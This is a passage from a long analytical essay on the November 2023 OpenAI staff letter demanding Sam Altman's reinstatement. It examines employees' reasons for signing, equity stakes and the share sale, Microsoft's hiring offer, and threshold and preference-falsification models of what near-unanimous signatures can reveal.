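Fear would also have pushed people mostly toward signing. Microsoft had promised jobs under Altman and Brockman to anyone who came, so an employee who expected most colleagues to leave could expect to work for Altman whether or not the board gave in, and refusing to sign might annoy him. Signing could cause trouble only if the board won and most people stayed, and even then, directors who had just lost control of the staff were unlikely to start by punishing 700 of them. Even someone with a mild fear of Altman therefore had a reason to sign. How many people reasoned this way is unknown. None of the signers who testified about their own reasons is reported to have mentioned it, though people are often slow to admit acting out of fear.

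### Leopold Aschenbrenner

The best-documented refusal is Aschenbrenner's. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there had been pressure to sign and that he had declined. Like Leike, he agreed that the directors should go, but he objected to the letter's terms.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, about five months after the letter, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his longer account. In his account, he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and technical secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and OpenAI's personnel department gave him a formal warning. Months afterwards, the company accused him of leaking a document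 on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. He replied that such sharing was normal and that he had removed anything sensitive. He said the line OpenAI objected to mentioned planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timetable similar to one the company had already published.

He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment, but a spokeswoman later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Neither he nor OpenAI has said that he lost his job for refusing to sign.

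Only one conversation connects Aschenbrenner's firing to the letter. He said that before his firing, a lawyer questioned his loyalty to OpenAI and that of his Superalignment colleagues, and asked what he had been doing during the "board events". That question understandably alarmed people. If he remembers it correctly, someone acting for OpenAI thought an employee's conduct that week still mattered months later. But an investigator looking into leaks, who knew he had previously gone to directors without telling management, might have asked about that week without caring about the letter.

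Another dismissal makes it less likely that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for not signing. The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired both him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Izmailov was among the first 505 people to sign the letter, so he would have been an odd target if OpenAI had been punishing disloyalty over it.

Aschenbrenner's story is better evidence about OpenAI's culture than about the letter. If the warning came because he took a security concern to the board, OpenAI punished an employee for informing the people legally in charge of the company. That would be a serious fault even if every non-signer kept their job. As thezvi cautioned when summarizing the interview, this is only one side of the story, and Aschenbrenner had just lost his job.

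### What became of the others

Refusers whom OpenAI left alone have had little reason to give interviews. The September 2024 tally of departures gives a rough idea of how many such refusers there might be. By then, at least 19 of the 68 employees missing from the 702-name copy of the letter had left (28%), compared with at least 37 of the 702 people on it (about 5%). Sherwood News, using employment records, found 41 departures among the 702.

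The gap is large, but reprisals are only one possible cause. Someone who disliked where OpenAI was heading in November 2023 was less likely to sign and more likely to leave within a year. Safety researchers were overrepresented among those who didn't sign, and many of them left as their team lost its leaders. People with no obvious part in the dispute also left, including a recruiter and a marketer.

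Roughly 45 of the 68 signed later on Monday, so we cannot tell from the tally what happened to the 23 who never did. If all 19 known leavers were among the 23, only four of the 23 were still at OpenAI ten months later. If the leavers were spread evenly over the 68, about 17 of the 23 were still there. The true number is probably in between, because people who never signed were presumably more likely to leave than people who signed a few hours late.

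The known individuals had varied fates:

- Leike, whose name is missing from the copy, went on leading the Superalignment team until he resigned six months later.
- Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder whose name is also missing, left in February 2024 and wrote on X that no particular event or drama had caused it.
- Kokotajlo left that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI became more powerful.
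- Leo Gao, an alignment researcher missing from the copy, stayed and did well. He was the first author of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper OpenAI published in November 2025.

Gao may have signed late on Monday, so his case doesn't prove that someone could refuse and still do well. But his name was missing from the most widely circulated copy of the letter, and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to punish people for not being on it could have targeted him.

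Signing did not reliably separate loyal employees from critics either. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. At least five of the filers named in Goldman (2025) do not appear on the 702-name copy of the letter, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team. But Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who also joined the brief, was among the first 505 to sign the letter.

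There is somewhat better evidence that people suffered for helping to bring about the firing. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati faced "lingering resentment" over her role in it, among other pressures, before she left in September 2024. Her spokesperson disputed the account and said that burnout and management struggles had played no part in her decision. Murati's signature was the first on the letter, but that evidently did not satisfy everyone. Still, she kept one of the most senior jobs in the company for ten months, which is hard to reconcile with a systematic purge.

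The evidence that OpenAI punished people for not signing is thin. It consists of one reported question from a lawyer and a difference in departure rates that has several innocent explanations. But staff could not have known on 20 November how non-signers would be treated, so what matters for interpreting the signatures is what they expected to happen if they refused. The evidence about those expectations is Toner's second-hand claim, a few anonymous remarks about pressure, and Aschenbrenner's recollection.

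### Which claims the reasons support

| Stated reason | Who gave it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| To stop OpenAI from collapsing | Sutskever, Murati and Campbell, under oath | Preference claim |
| To avoid working for Microsoft | Campbell, under oath; anonymous staff | Preference claim; in Campbell's case, also the view that OpenAI took safety more seriously than Microsoft |
| To protect equity | Anonymous staff | Preference claim |
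| To keep Altman as chief executive | Murati, under oath | Preference claim, and limited trust in him as a leader |
| Pressure from others | Anonymous staff; Aschenbrenner, who resisted it | None of the three |
| Fear of Altman | Toner, about other people | None of the three, and evidence against the trust and culture claims if she is right |

The claim that most employees preferred Altman's return holds up against this evidence. Of the listed reasons for signing, only pressure and fear could make someone sign without preferring his return. At least 363 of the 747 signers would have had to sign against their own wishes for fewer than half of the 770 employees to have preferred it, and nothing in the testimony or interviews suggests that many did.

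The number of signatures gives no estimate of how many people trusted Altman, because a signer could have any of the first three reasons in the table and still distrust him. Of the three signers who explained under oath why they signed, two said that Altman had deceived people, and the third said she signed only because the alternative was worse. These three are far from typical, and the researchers' resignations on the Friday suggest that others trusted him a great deal.

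The only evidence for the culture claim is Campbell's comparison of OpenAI with Microsoft, and she later left OpenAI's safety work because it was being dismantled.

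## The pending sale of employee shares

When the board fired Altman, an offer to buy OpenAI employees' equity was about two weeks from closing, at roughly three times the valuation of that spring. The employee who told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive added that "millions and millions" of dollars were at stake, according to DailyAI. The financial explanation of the letter is that most signers thought the same way and wanted Altman back because the sale and the value of the equity they could not yet sell both depended on him.

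### Profit participation units

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs). According to Sherwood News, it gave these instead of the stock options and restricted stock that startups usually give employees. A PPU was a claim on a share of OpenAI's future profits, up to a cap. OpenAI was not making a profit, so employees earned nothing from just holding PPUs.

Startup employees usually get money for their equity when their company goes public or a larger company buys it. OpenAI had no plans to go public and had become too expensive for almost any buyer. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that, in the near term, staff could get money for their units only by selling them to investors. In practice they had to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy from many employees at once at a set price. OpenAI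 had completed only two by November 2023, one in mid-2021 and one between April and June 2023, so anyone who missed a sale could not count on another soon.

OpenAI also controlled who took part. In at least two of its first three tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of units but former employees only $2 million, and former employees usually had to wait some months longer. Those who had joined a competitor had to sell through separate deals outside the official offer. Company documents also let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it chose, which alarmed people who had reported their units to the tax authorities as worth $0 when they received them. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required anyone to sell at $0. In June 2024 it gave up the buyback power and the separate sales limits for former employees, according to *OpenAI walks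 back controversial stock sale policies* (CNBC, 2024).

These rules would have let OpenAI punish people it disliked, but they probably explain few signatures. Some employees learned of the harshest terms only in May 2024, and one who resigned soon afterwards told colleagues they were "shocked and angered". The ordinary sales limits were more relevant in November 2023. Anyone who carried out the letter's threat to resign would have become a former employee, with a lower sales limit and a longer wait to sell, if the sale still happened.

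### The Thrive Capital offer

Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture capital firm, led the new offer. The Information first reported that the offer would value OpenAI at $80 billion or more, and the figure settled at about $86 billion. For the spring sale, The Information reported a valuation of $27 billion, CNBC (2023) reported around $28 billion, and *The New York Times*, as relayed by OODA Loop, reported around $29 billion. By any of these figures, OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled in about six months.

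The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, and possibly more. Divided among 770 employees, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The true average would have been lower, because former employees and some existing investors were selling too.

The sale's prospects changed with Altman's chances of returning. On Saturday, The Information reported that the offer, which was in its final stages and could have closed as early as December, was now in jeopardy. Three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected a sale, or expected a lower price. By night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, after talks on their return had failed, Shontell wrote that the investors had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

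After Sam Altman returned, the sale went ahead at the same valuation. Employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that OpenAI had completed the deal by mid-February.

Most of this comes from unnamed people, and the claim that the deal was dead was Shontell's own judgment. After the crisis, a Thrive spokesperson said only that the firm remained "committed" to OpenAI. It is unclear whether Thrive would have abandoned the deal, but an employee deciding whether to sign on Monday had good reason to think it might.

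Later sales were far larger. More than 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. In 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

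### One employee's stakes

Business Insider's interviewees gave figures for a typical package, which Sohail repeats: a base salary starting at about $300,000 and equity worth $2 million over four years. Suppose an engineer with that package had been at OpenAI for exactly two years when the board fired Altman. The example needs several more assumptions:

- Her whole grant is worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation, and she earns it evenly over four years. She therefore has $1 million of vested units, meaning units she has already earned, and $1 million still to earn.
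- The value of a unit rises and falls in proportion to OpenAI's valuation.
- She is allowed to sell all her vested units, and does. The rest keep the sale price until she earns them.
- The "lower price" is half, or $43 billion. Nobody reported a specific figure.
- If OpenAI collapses, her units are worthless and her next employer gives her no equity.
- If she moves to Microsoft, so do most of her colleagues, so her OpenAI units are worthless in that case too.
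- Her salary is the same in every case, so it drops out. So do taxes.

| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Equity still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale closes at $86 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Sale closes at $43 billion | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| OpenAI collapses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Microsoft replaces all her units | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
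| Microsoft replaces only her unvested units | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

The difference between the best and worst outcomes is nearly seven years' base salary. Altman's return is the best outcome for her under every version of the Microsoft offer, because even if Microsoft replaced everything, she would get stock later instead of $1 million in cash within weeks.

The table's figures depend heavily on some of the assumptions. If the $2 million was the grant's value at the spring valuation, every figure should be about three times as large. The collapse row probably overstates the loss, since an OpenAI researcher could easily have found a new job that came with equity. Salesforce's offer to researchers covered equity as well as cash, according to Fortune (2023). With a matching grant from a new employer, she would lose only the $1 million she had already earned. If her units paid out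 only on growth since the date of her grant, as similar claims on profits often do, she would lose more from a fall in the valuation than the table shows.

The engineer had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but a much weaker one to sign. Suppose she thought that without him there was an even chance of a half-price sale or a collapse. Her expected total would then be $0.5 million, compared with $2 million if he returned, so his return would be worth $1.5 million to her. But hers was one of hundreds of signatures. If it raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing was worth $1,500 to her. That is enough reason to add a name to a document, but not enough to outweigh a serious objection to the letter. The value of signing would also have fallen as more people signed, because the 700th signature was less likely to change the board's mind than the 300th.

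The threat to leave also put the signers' own money at risk. If the board had refused their demands and the staff had gone to Microsoft, their departure would have ended the share sale. An employee who signed for the money must therefore have expected the board to give in or Microsoft to make up the loss.

### Microsoft's promise to match pay

Microsoft took the plan to hire OpenAI's staff seriously. By Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary. The company estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition, according to GeekWire. He also testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft therefore had a strong motive to treat OpenAI's staff well.

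It is less clear what the $25 billion would have covered. GeekWire describes it as enough to match employees' pay and their *unvested* equity. But Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, quotes a report by The Information on texts that Lightcap sent to Altman and Nadella. Lightcap wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with Sutskever's *vested* units. He is unlikely to have counted vested units only for Sutskever, so the $25 billion probably included everyone else's. The last two rows of the table show the difference this would make for the engineer in the example.

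Staff could not have settled the question on Monday. They knew then that Microsoft had jobs for them, and some may have heard privately that it would match every OpenAI employee's compensation, but Microsoft had not yet promised this publicly. According to the report Siegler quotes, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, made that promise on Tuesday, the day the board took Altman back. By then at least 747 people had signed the letter.

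Even Scott's promise was not a contract. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to replace the units with its own stock, which key employees would earn over several years. Anger among Microsoft's existing staff might also have made it harder for the company to be generous. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff* (2023) quotes one who asked how many loyal colleagues had worked 12-hour days all year in fear of being laid off.

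### Testing the financial explanation

Sherwood News said in a 2024 commentary on the firing that most staff preferred a traditional startup, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. If money was the main reason for signing, people with less to lose should have been less likely to sign. Three groups offer a partial test of this.

OpenAI had about 400 employees when it finished its spring 2023 share sale, according to The Information. By November it had 770. At least 370 people, nearly half the staff, had therefore been there for less than about eight months, and most of them would have had few vested units or none. In a December 2024 sale, employees could sell only equity they had received more than two years earlier, and only about 400 people qualified at a company of more than 2,000, according to Fortune (2024). If the same rule applied in 2023, most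 signers could not have sold anything, but no report confirms that it did.

Only 23 employees never signed, so at least 347 of the 370 newcomers (94%) signed. The chance to sell units that winter therefore cannot explain why the newcomers, who were nearly half the company, signed. But they did have money at stake. Someone hired in the spring had seen the value of their grant roughly triple on paper, and would lose that gain if OpenAI collapsed. The newcomers' high signing rate is evidence against the idea that people signed to save the sale, but not against the broader idea that they signed to protect their equity.

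If Lightcap's $25 billion counted only current staff, it averaged more than $32 million per employee, or 16 times the typical package, so a small number of early or senior people must have held much of it. The sale was a minor matter for them and mattered more to people like the engineer. Each person could sell at most $10 million, which is a tenth of a $100 million holding, and the whole $1 billion sale would have turned only about 4% of the staff's equity into cash. The largest holders therefore had the most reason to care about OpenAI's long-term value.

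Senior executives signed early, as the financial explanation predicts. But they were also leading the campaign to bring Altman back, so their early signatures don't show whether they were motivated by money or loyalty.

Sutskever is the only large holder whose view of his equity is on record. He testified under oath that he was not worried that Saturday about losing it. Musk's lawyer then asked what he had thought it was worth, but Sutskever's lawyer cited his financial privacy and told him not to give a number, and he didn't. Lightcap's texts imply that Sutskever's vested units alone were worth about $4 billion.

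That figure may be rough. Reuters reported that Sutskever valued his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025, when OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) had reported the same valuation for a planned share sale. If a $4 billion stake had grown in proportion to OpenAI's valuation, it would have been worth about $23 billion. Sutskever may have sold or given away units, and his share may have shrunk as OpenAI raised money and changed its structure. But Lightcap was also texting in the middle of a crisis and may have been imprecise. Lightcap's figure of $25 billion for everyone else deserves the same caution.

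Sutskever's denial is believable, but it covers only Saturday, and he signed on Monday, when the sale seemed to be off. His vote to fire Altman doesn't show that he was indifferent to the money, even though he held one of the largest stakes in the company at the time. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the firing, so he may not have realized that the vote endangered his equity.

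Someone with few vested units would have lost little by moving to Microsoft, provided that Microsoft matched the rest. Such people had less financial reason to insist on Altman's return, but they also had less to lose by threatening to leave, and the letter combined the demand with the threat. The financial explanation therefore doesn't clearly predict whether they would sign. Comparing signatures before and after Scott's promise doesn't help either, because almost everyone had already signed when he made it.

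A better test compares people with similar pay but different opinions. OpenAI's safety researchers presumably received PPUs on much the same terms as other researchers, and they faced the same threat to the sale. Yet judging by the tally of departures, they seem to have signed less readily than the rest of the company. If so, people's opinions of Altman or the board, and not only money, affected whether they signed, or at least how quickly. The tally is only a rough guide, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much equity each person held.

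OpenAI could run a much better test of the financial explanation, because it knows the size and date of every grant, and the shared Google document may have preserved the order in which people signed. If employees with large vested holdings signed hours before equally senior colleagues with small ones, that would support this explanation. No one has published such a comparison.

### Money and confidence in Altman

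An employee who signed to protect their equity may also have sincerely believed in Altman. Their units would be valuable only if OpenAI did well, and they may have thought he was the best person to make that happen. They had some grounds for this, since the company's valuation had tripled under him in six months. People with much of their wealth in a company also have good reason to think carefully about who should run it. On this view, the financial stake makes the signatures more informative, because signers stood to lose money if they were wrong.

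This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a financial motive makes a signature insincere. But it supports confidence only in Altman's commercial ability, which is just part of the trust claim, since a person can be excellent at raising money and still mislead directors. Signers may not even have rated his commercial ability highly. If they believed that the investors would withdraw without him, they had reason to want him back whether or not the investors were right about him.

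OpenAI barred directors with a financial stake from voting on choices between the company's value and its mission, because people who stand to gain from a decision may judge it badly even when they are honest. Almost every signer probably held units, so under the same rule hardly any of the 747 could have voted on such a choice.

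## What a public signature can reveal: the theory

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back whatever their colleagues did, but peer pressure and the shared threat to leave grew stronger as more people signed. Social scientists have studied for decades how people's choices depend on how many others join in, mostly in dictatorships, riots and strikes, and some of their reasoning applies to a letter in a shared Google document.

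### Preference falsification

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including many of their leaders, because people who had come to dislike their government hid their dislike for as long as the opposition looked weak. He called publicly stating a preference that differs from your private one "preference falsification". For Kuran, a private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot.

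In his model, someone with private preference *x* who publicly takes position *y* gets a total benefit of

V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reward or punishment a person gets from others for taking that position, and it improves as more people take the same side. N is the value of being true to oneself, and it falls as *y* moves away from *x*. The formula does not include the outcome, because one person among thousands hardly affects it. Once a side is popular enough, R can outweigh N for everybody. Kuran gives an example in which one side has unanimous public support although some of its supporters privately agree almost entirely with the other side. He also cites the new party the Shah formed four years before the Iranian revolution. Most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, but later accounts revealed that many privately resented having to.

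At OpenAI, the rewards for signing would have been the approval of colleagues and the goodwill of a chief executive who might soon return. Pressure could also come from below. The Irish Times reported that over the weekend staff had increasingly pressed Sutskever, one of the company's most senior people, to change sides. In a later formal model, Golman proposes that people feel pressure to express popular opinions because others treat opinions as clues to a person's values, and may treat people with the "right" values better. Others could therefore have doubted the loyalty of someone who did not sign, even if that person, like Aschenbrenner, objected only to the letter's terms.

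Kuran's definition of preference falsification leaves out many of the mixed motives for signing. An engineer who signed to protect her equity would have voted the same way in secret, so she was not falsifying her preference. The same is true of Campbell, who wanted Altman back because she feared Microsoft more. The definition covers only people who would privately have voted against the letter's demands, and the theory gives no way to estimate how many there were. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book on the subject, complained that it mostly took the rewards and penalties as given.

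In the model, people with the strongest private objections hold out longest because they find it hardest to hide their views. The 23 people who never signed therefore probably include some of the board's firmest supporters, along with people who were away. Their number is a poor guide to how many signers had milder doubts.

### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have already chosen each one. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does.

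Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot after seeing one other person do it, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Newspapers would presumably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

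The general version is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or less, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step *t*. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Sudden jumps do not require an oddly constructed crowd. Granovetter also tries thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. When the standard deviation is just under about 12.2, roughly six people riot. When it is slightly larger, nearly everyone does.

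OpenAI's staff were in much the same position as the crowd in Granovetter's model. Each employee had to sign or not sign, could see a running list of names, and faced less risk as the list grew. Granovetter applies the model to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky. He also shows how friends' decisions can matter more than strangers'. Suppose a woman will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. She has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. If she counts each friend twice, she sees 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Similarly, an employee who spent Sunday night in a house full of colleagues who wanted Altman back could have felt that nearly everyone was signing well before that was true.

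Another lab whose staff held almost the same opinions might therefore have produced a letter with 40 names, or none, so it is risky to compare the mood at two companies by the size of their letters. A person's threshold also doesn't show what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought it right to break the law nor particularly wanted to, but would have lost status by admitting it.

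The model is of little use if people are not reacting to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, and accepts that most of them are responding to the rain. Monday's signing may have been partly like this. Within a few hours, everyone at OpenAI learned that Altman was not coming back, that they had another new interim chief executive, and that Microsoft was hiring. Hundreds of people could have reached the same decision separately.

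The order in which people signed might help to distinguish a cascade from an umbrella case, since Granovetter suggests using it as a rough measure of their thresholds. But the first public count was already 505, by which time any cascade would have been well under way, and the slow document also muddled the order. The September 2024 tally of departures allows a crude check. Reluctant signers would presumably have been more likely to leave, and at least 24 of the first 505 signers had left by then (4.8%), compared with at least 13 of the next 197 (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the second group was much more reluctant than the first. The check leaves out the last 45 or so signers, whose names are unknown.

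### The letter as a joint threat

The board could have accepted losing 50 employees, but it could not have run the company without 750. The threat to leave worked only if nearly everyone joined in, which gave people a reason to sign that had little to do with Altman.

An employee with no strong view of Altman might mainly want to keep working with her colleagues. If nearly everyone signs, either the board gives in and OpenAI survives, or the staff move to Microsoft together. Her own signature will hardly change which of these happens, but signing keeps her on good terms with the people she will be working with. If few people sign, the directors stay in charge, and she has publicly called them incompetent without removing them.

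Suppose that signing is worth 1 unit to her if most of her colleagues sign and costs her 3 units if they don't. Let *m* be the chance, in her view, that most will sign, and let *d* be how much she dislikes the letter itself. If she positively wants to support it, *d* is negative. She signs if

m − 3(1 − m) > d

At even odds the left side is −1, so she signs only if supporting the letter for its own sake is worth more than 1 unit to her. When she is 95% sure that most people will sign, the left side is 0.8, and she signs even if she moderately dislikes the letter. An early signature is therefore evidence that the signer wanted the letter to succeed, while a late one shows only that she did not object strongly enough to refuse when most of her colleagues were signing. By mid-morning on Monday, anyone who looked at the list could see that most of the company would sign.

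Situations like this can have more than one stable outcome. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes this as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time as Granovetter. The same OpenAI staff, with the same opinions, could have produced a letter that nearly everyone signed or one that hardly anyone did.

A joint threat also needs a demand that everyone can agree on quickly. Altman's return was the obvious choice, because the jobs at Microsoft would be under him and the investors wanted him back. Someone who didn't admire him could still accept his return as the quickest way to keep OpenAI together. This differs from preference falsification, because such a person sincerely wanted the letter's demands met and would have voted for them in private.

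### Why anyone signed first

These models also give the best reason not to dismiss the signatures. People who signed when the list was nearly empty could not have been persuaded by pressure from it. In Kuran's theory, no shift in expectations, however large, can start a bandwagon if too few people privately favor the change. The staff would probably not have produced anything like the November 2023 letter for a chief executive whom most of them disliked. They could have used the same threat to demand a new board and a different chief executive.

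The rarity of such letters supports the same conclusion. Paul Graham wrote of the standoff that he "wouldn't have thought such a thing was even possible" (quoted in Reason, 2023). Startup employees often have valuable equity and colleagues who watch what they do, and boards often fire chief executives. If those conditions were enough to produce near-unanimous letters, such letters would be common. But OpenAI was also unusual in other ways. After its board fired the chief executive, one of the world's largest companies offered to hire him and the entire staff.

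The first signers took a real risk, because the board had just refused to take Altman back and nobody could know how many colleagues would join them. Microsoft's offer made failure less dangerous but not harmless. If it cut the harm to a signer from a failed letter from 3 units to 1, an employee who thought the letter equally likely to succeed or fail would still have signed only if she had no objection to it.

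Some employees went further than signing, before the letter existed. The Information reported that dozens announced internally on Sunday night that they were quitting, after Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return. The report relied on one unnamed source, and some of the employees may have waited for Microsoft's announcement about two hours later. Still, anyone who quit before that announcement had less protection than the letter's signers.

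How many committed people it takes to start a cascade depends on everyone else's thresholds. In Granovetter's first example, one person is enough. In one of Kuran's, support spreads to everyone once people expect more than 20% to join, which at OpenAI would be 154 people. Kuran gives influential people more weight, so fewer would be enough if they were senior. The letter listed Murati first and other executives soon after. An employee who saw those names at 3 a.m. had good reason to think the letter would succeed, so signing was safer for her than starting a petition is for an ordinary worker.

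The early signatures and resignations are good evidence that Altman had a core of committed supporters, perhaps a hundred or more. The several hundred people who signed later may have been equally enthusiastic, or may have signed because others had.

### How many doubters could 747 signatures hide?

The number of hidden doubters depends on how likely a doubter was to sign. Call someone a supporter if they would have voted for the letter's demands in a secret ballot. Let *s* be the probability that a supporter signs, *o* the probability that a non-supporter signs, *q* the share of non-supporters among the staff, and *p* the share of staff who signed. Signatures come from both groups, so

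p = (1 − q)s + qo

Rearranging this gives

q = (s − p) / (s − o)

The observed share *p* is 747/770, or 97.0%. Suppose *s* is 99%, which allows for a few supporters who were ill, traveling or asleep.

| Chance that a non-supporter signs (*o*) | Non-supporters (*q*) | Number of non-supporters | Of these, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 31 | 16 |
| 80% | 10% | 81 | 64 |
| 90% | 22% | 170 | 153 |
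| 95% | 50% | 383 | 363 |
| 97% | 99% | 765 | 742 |

In the top row, the letter measures support almost as well as a vote would. In the bottom row, it is useless as evidence of support because supporters and non-supporters sign at nearly the same rate. The same count would appear at a company where almost nobody wanted Altman back. In 2024, thezvi argued that if OpenAI had retaliated against people who didn't sign, many others had probably signed to protect themselves, which would make "95% approval" meaningless. That is right if almost nobody could resist the pressure. But if one doubter in five was still willing to refuse, the count implies that only about a tenth of the staff were doubters.

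These estimates depend on a shortfall of only 15 signatures, since with *s* at 99% a staff made up entirely of supporters would have produced about 762. If every supporter was certain to sign, the shortfall is 23, and the first three estimates rise to 6%, 15% and 30%. If *s* was 98%, they fall to 2%, 5% and 12%. Nobody knows how many people were on leave or offline that Monday, so the formula is better for ruling out possibilities than for finding an exact number. For instance, a majority could have opposed the letter's demands only if about 95% of the opponents signed anyway.

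Safety researchers seem to have signed less readily than other staff, which hints that the pressure was weaker than that. If they hesitated because they doubted the letter, then people with doubts could and did hold back, at least for most of Monday. This makes it harder to argue that everyone else was coerced. However, safety researchers may have had unusually strong convictions, and a product engineer with milder doubts might have given in much sooner.

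A refusal is far more informative about an individual than a signature is. If 99% of supporters and 80% of non-supporters signed, non-supporters were 20 times as likely to refuse (20% against 1%), while supporters were only about 1.2 times as likely to sign.

### What the letter adds to each claim

The formula covers only whether staff wanted the letter's demands met, which is roughly the preference claim. The trust and culture claims need a more general tool, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of that evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying your earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds you should give it after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change your mind.

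The evidence here is that 97% of the staff signed a letter like this one within a day. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, and the last column shows the probability that someone who started at 50% should hold after seeing this evidence.

| Claim | Chance of such a letter if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: most staff preferred Altman's return to the alternatives | 60% | 3% | 20 | 95% |
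| Trust: most staff trusted the leadership | 47% | 16% | about 3 | 75% |
| Culture: the safety culture was sound | 35% | 28% | 1.25 | 56% |

All three claims concern the same letter, so a person who starts at 50% on each claim must give the letter the same overall probability in every row. Each pair of probabilities therefore averages to about 32%.

The letter strongly supports the preference claim because the claim could be false only if hundreds of people had signed against their wishes. Someone who thinks the pressure was extreme could raise the 3% to 15%. The ratio would then be 4 and the new probability 80%, which is still a large change.

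The joint threat to resign matters more for the claim that staff trusted Altman. People who distrusted him could sign to save the company, so a near-unanimous letter is quite possible without much trust. It is still less likely than with trust, because fewer people would have been willing to sign first if they distrusted him.

The letter is only weak evidence about the culture claim, because employees would have had much the same reasons to sign whether or not safety concerns reached the right people. Employees at a badly run lab would also have had equity to lose and been just as reluctant to move to Microsoft. The likelihood ratio is slightly above 1 because people probably like their managers more when those managers listen. But it could arguably be below 1. Where people find it easy to disagree, more than 23 out of 770 might refuse to sign, so near-unanimity could be a sign of fear. Swapping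 the two probabilities would lower the new probability to 44%. Neither version should change anyone's estimate much. With the first version, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the culture was sound should move to about 24%.

The 747 signatures are not independent evidence, so multiplying together a small likelihood ratio for each one would be a mistake. The signers had talked to each other, seen the same list, and heard the same warnings that the company would collapse. If these influences could make one person sign regardless of the safety culture, they could do the same for hundreds.

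### Resignations and secret ballots

A riskier act would have been better evidence of trust. Suppose an employee who trusted Altman had a 10% chance of resigning on the Friday, before anyone had offered jobs to the staff, and one who distrusted him had a 1% chance. A resignation would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of trust. A signature on Monday evening might be 99% likely from someone who trusted Altman and 95% likely from someone who didn't, for a ratio of only 1.04. But risky acts reveal little about the people who don't take them. Staying on Friday has a ratio of 0.91 in this example, so the resignations of three senior researchers are evidence that those three trusted Altman, but the fact that others stayed is only weak evidence that they didn't.

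A secret ballot could have covered everyone. Nobody could have rewarded or punished staff for their individual votes, so those with doubts would have had much less reason to hide them. If only 10% of non-supporters had voted for Altman's return, a 97% result would have meant that about 2% of the staff were against it.

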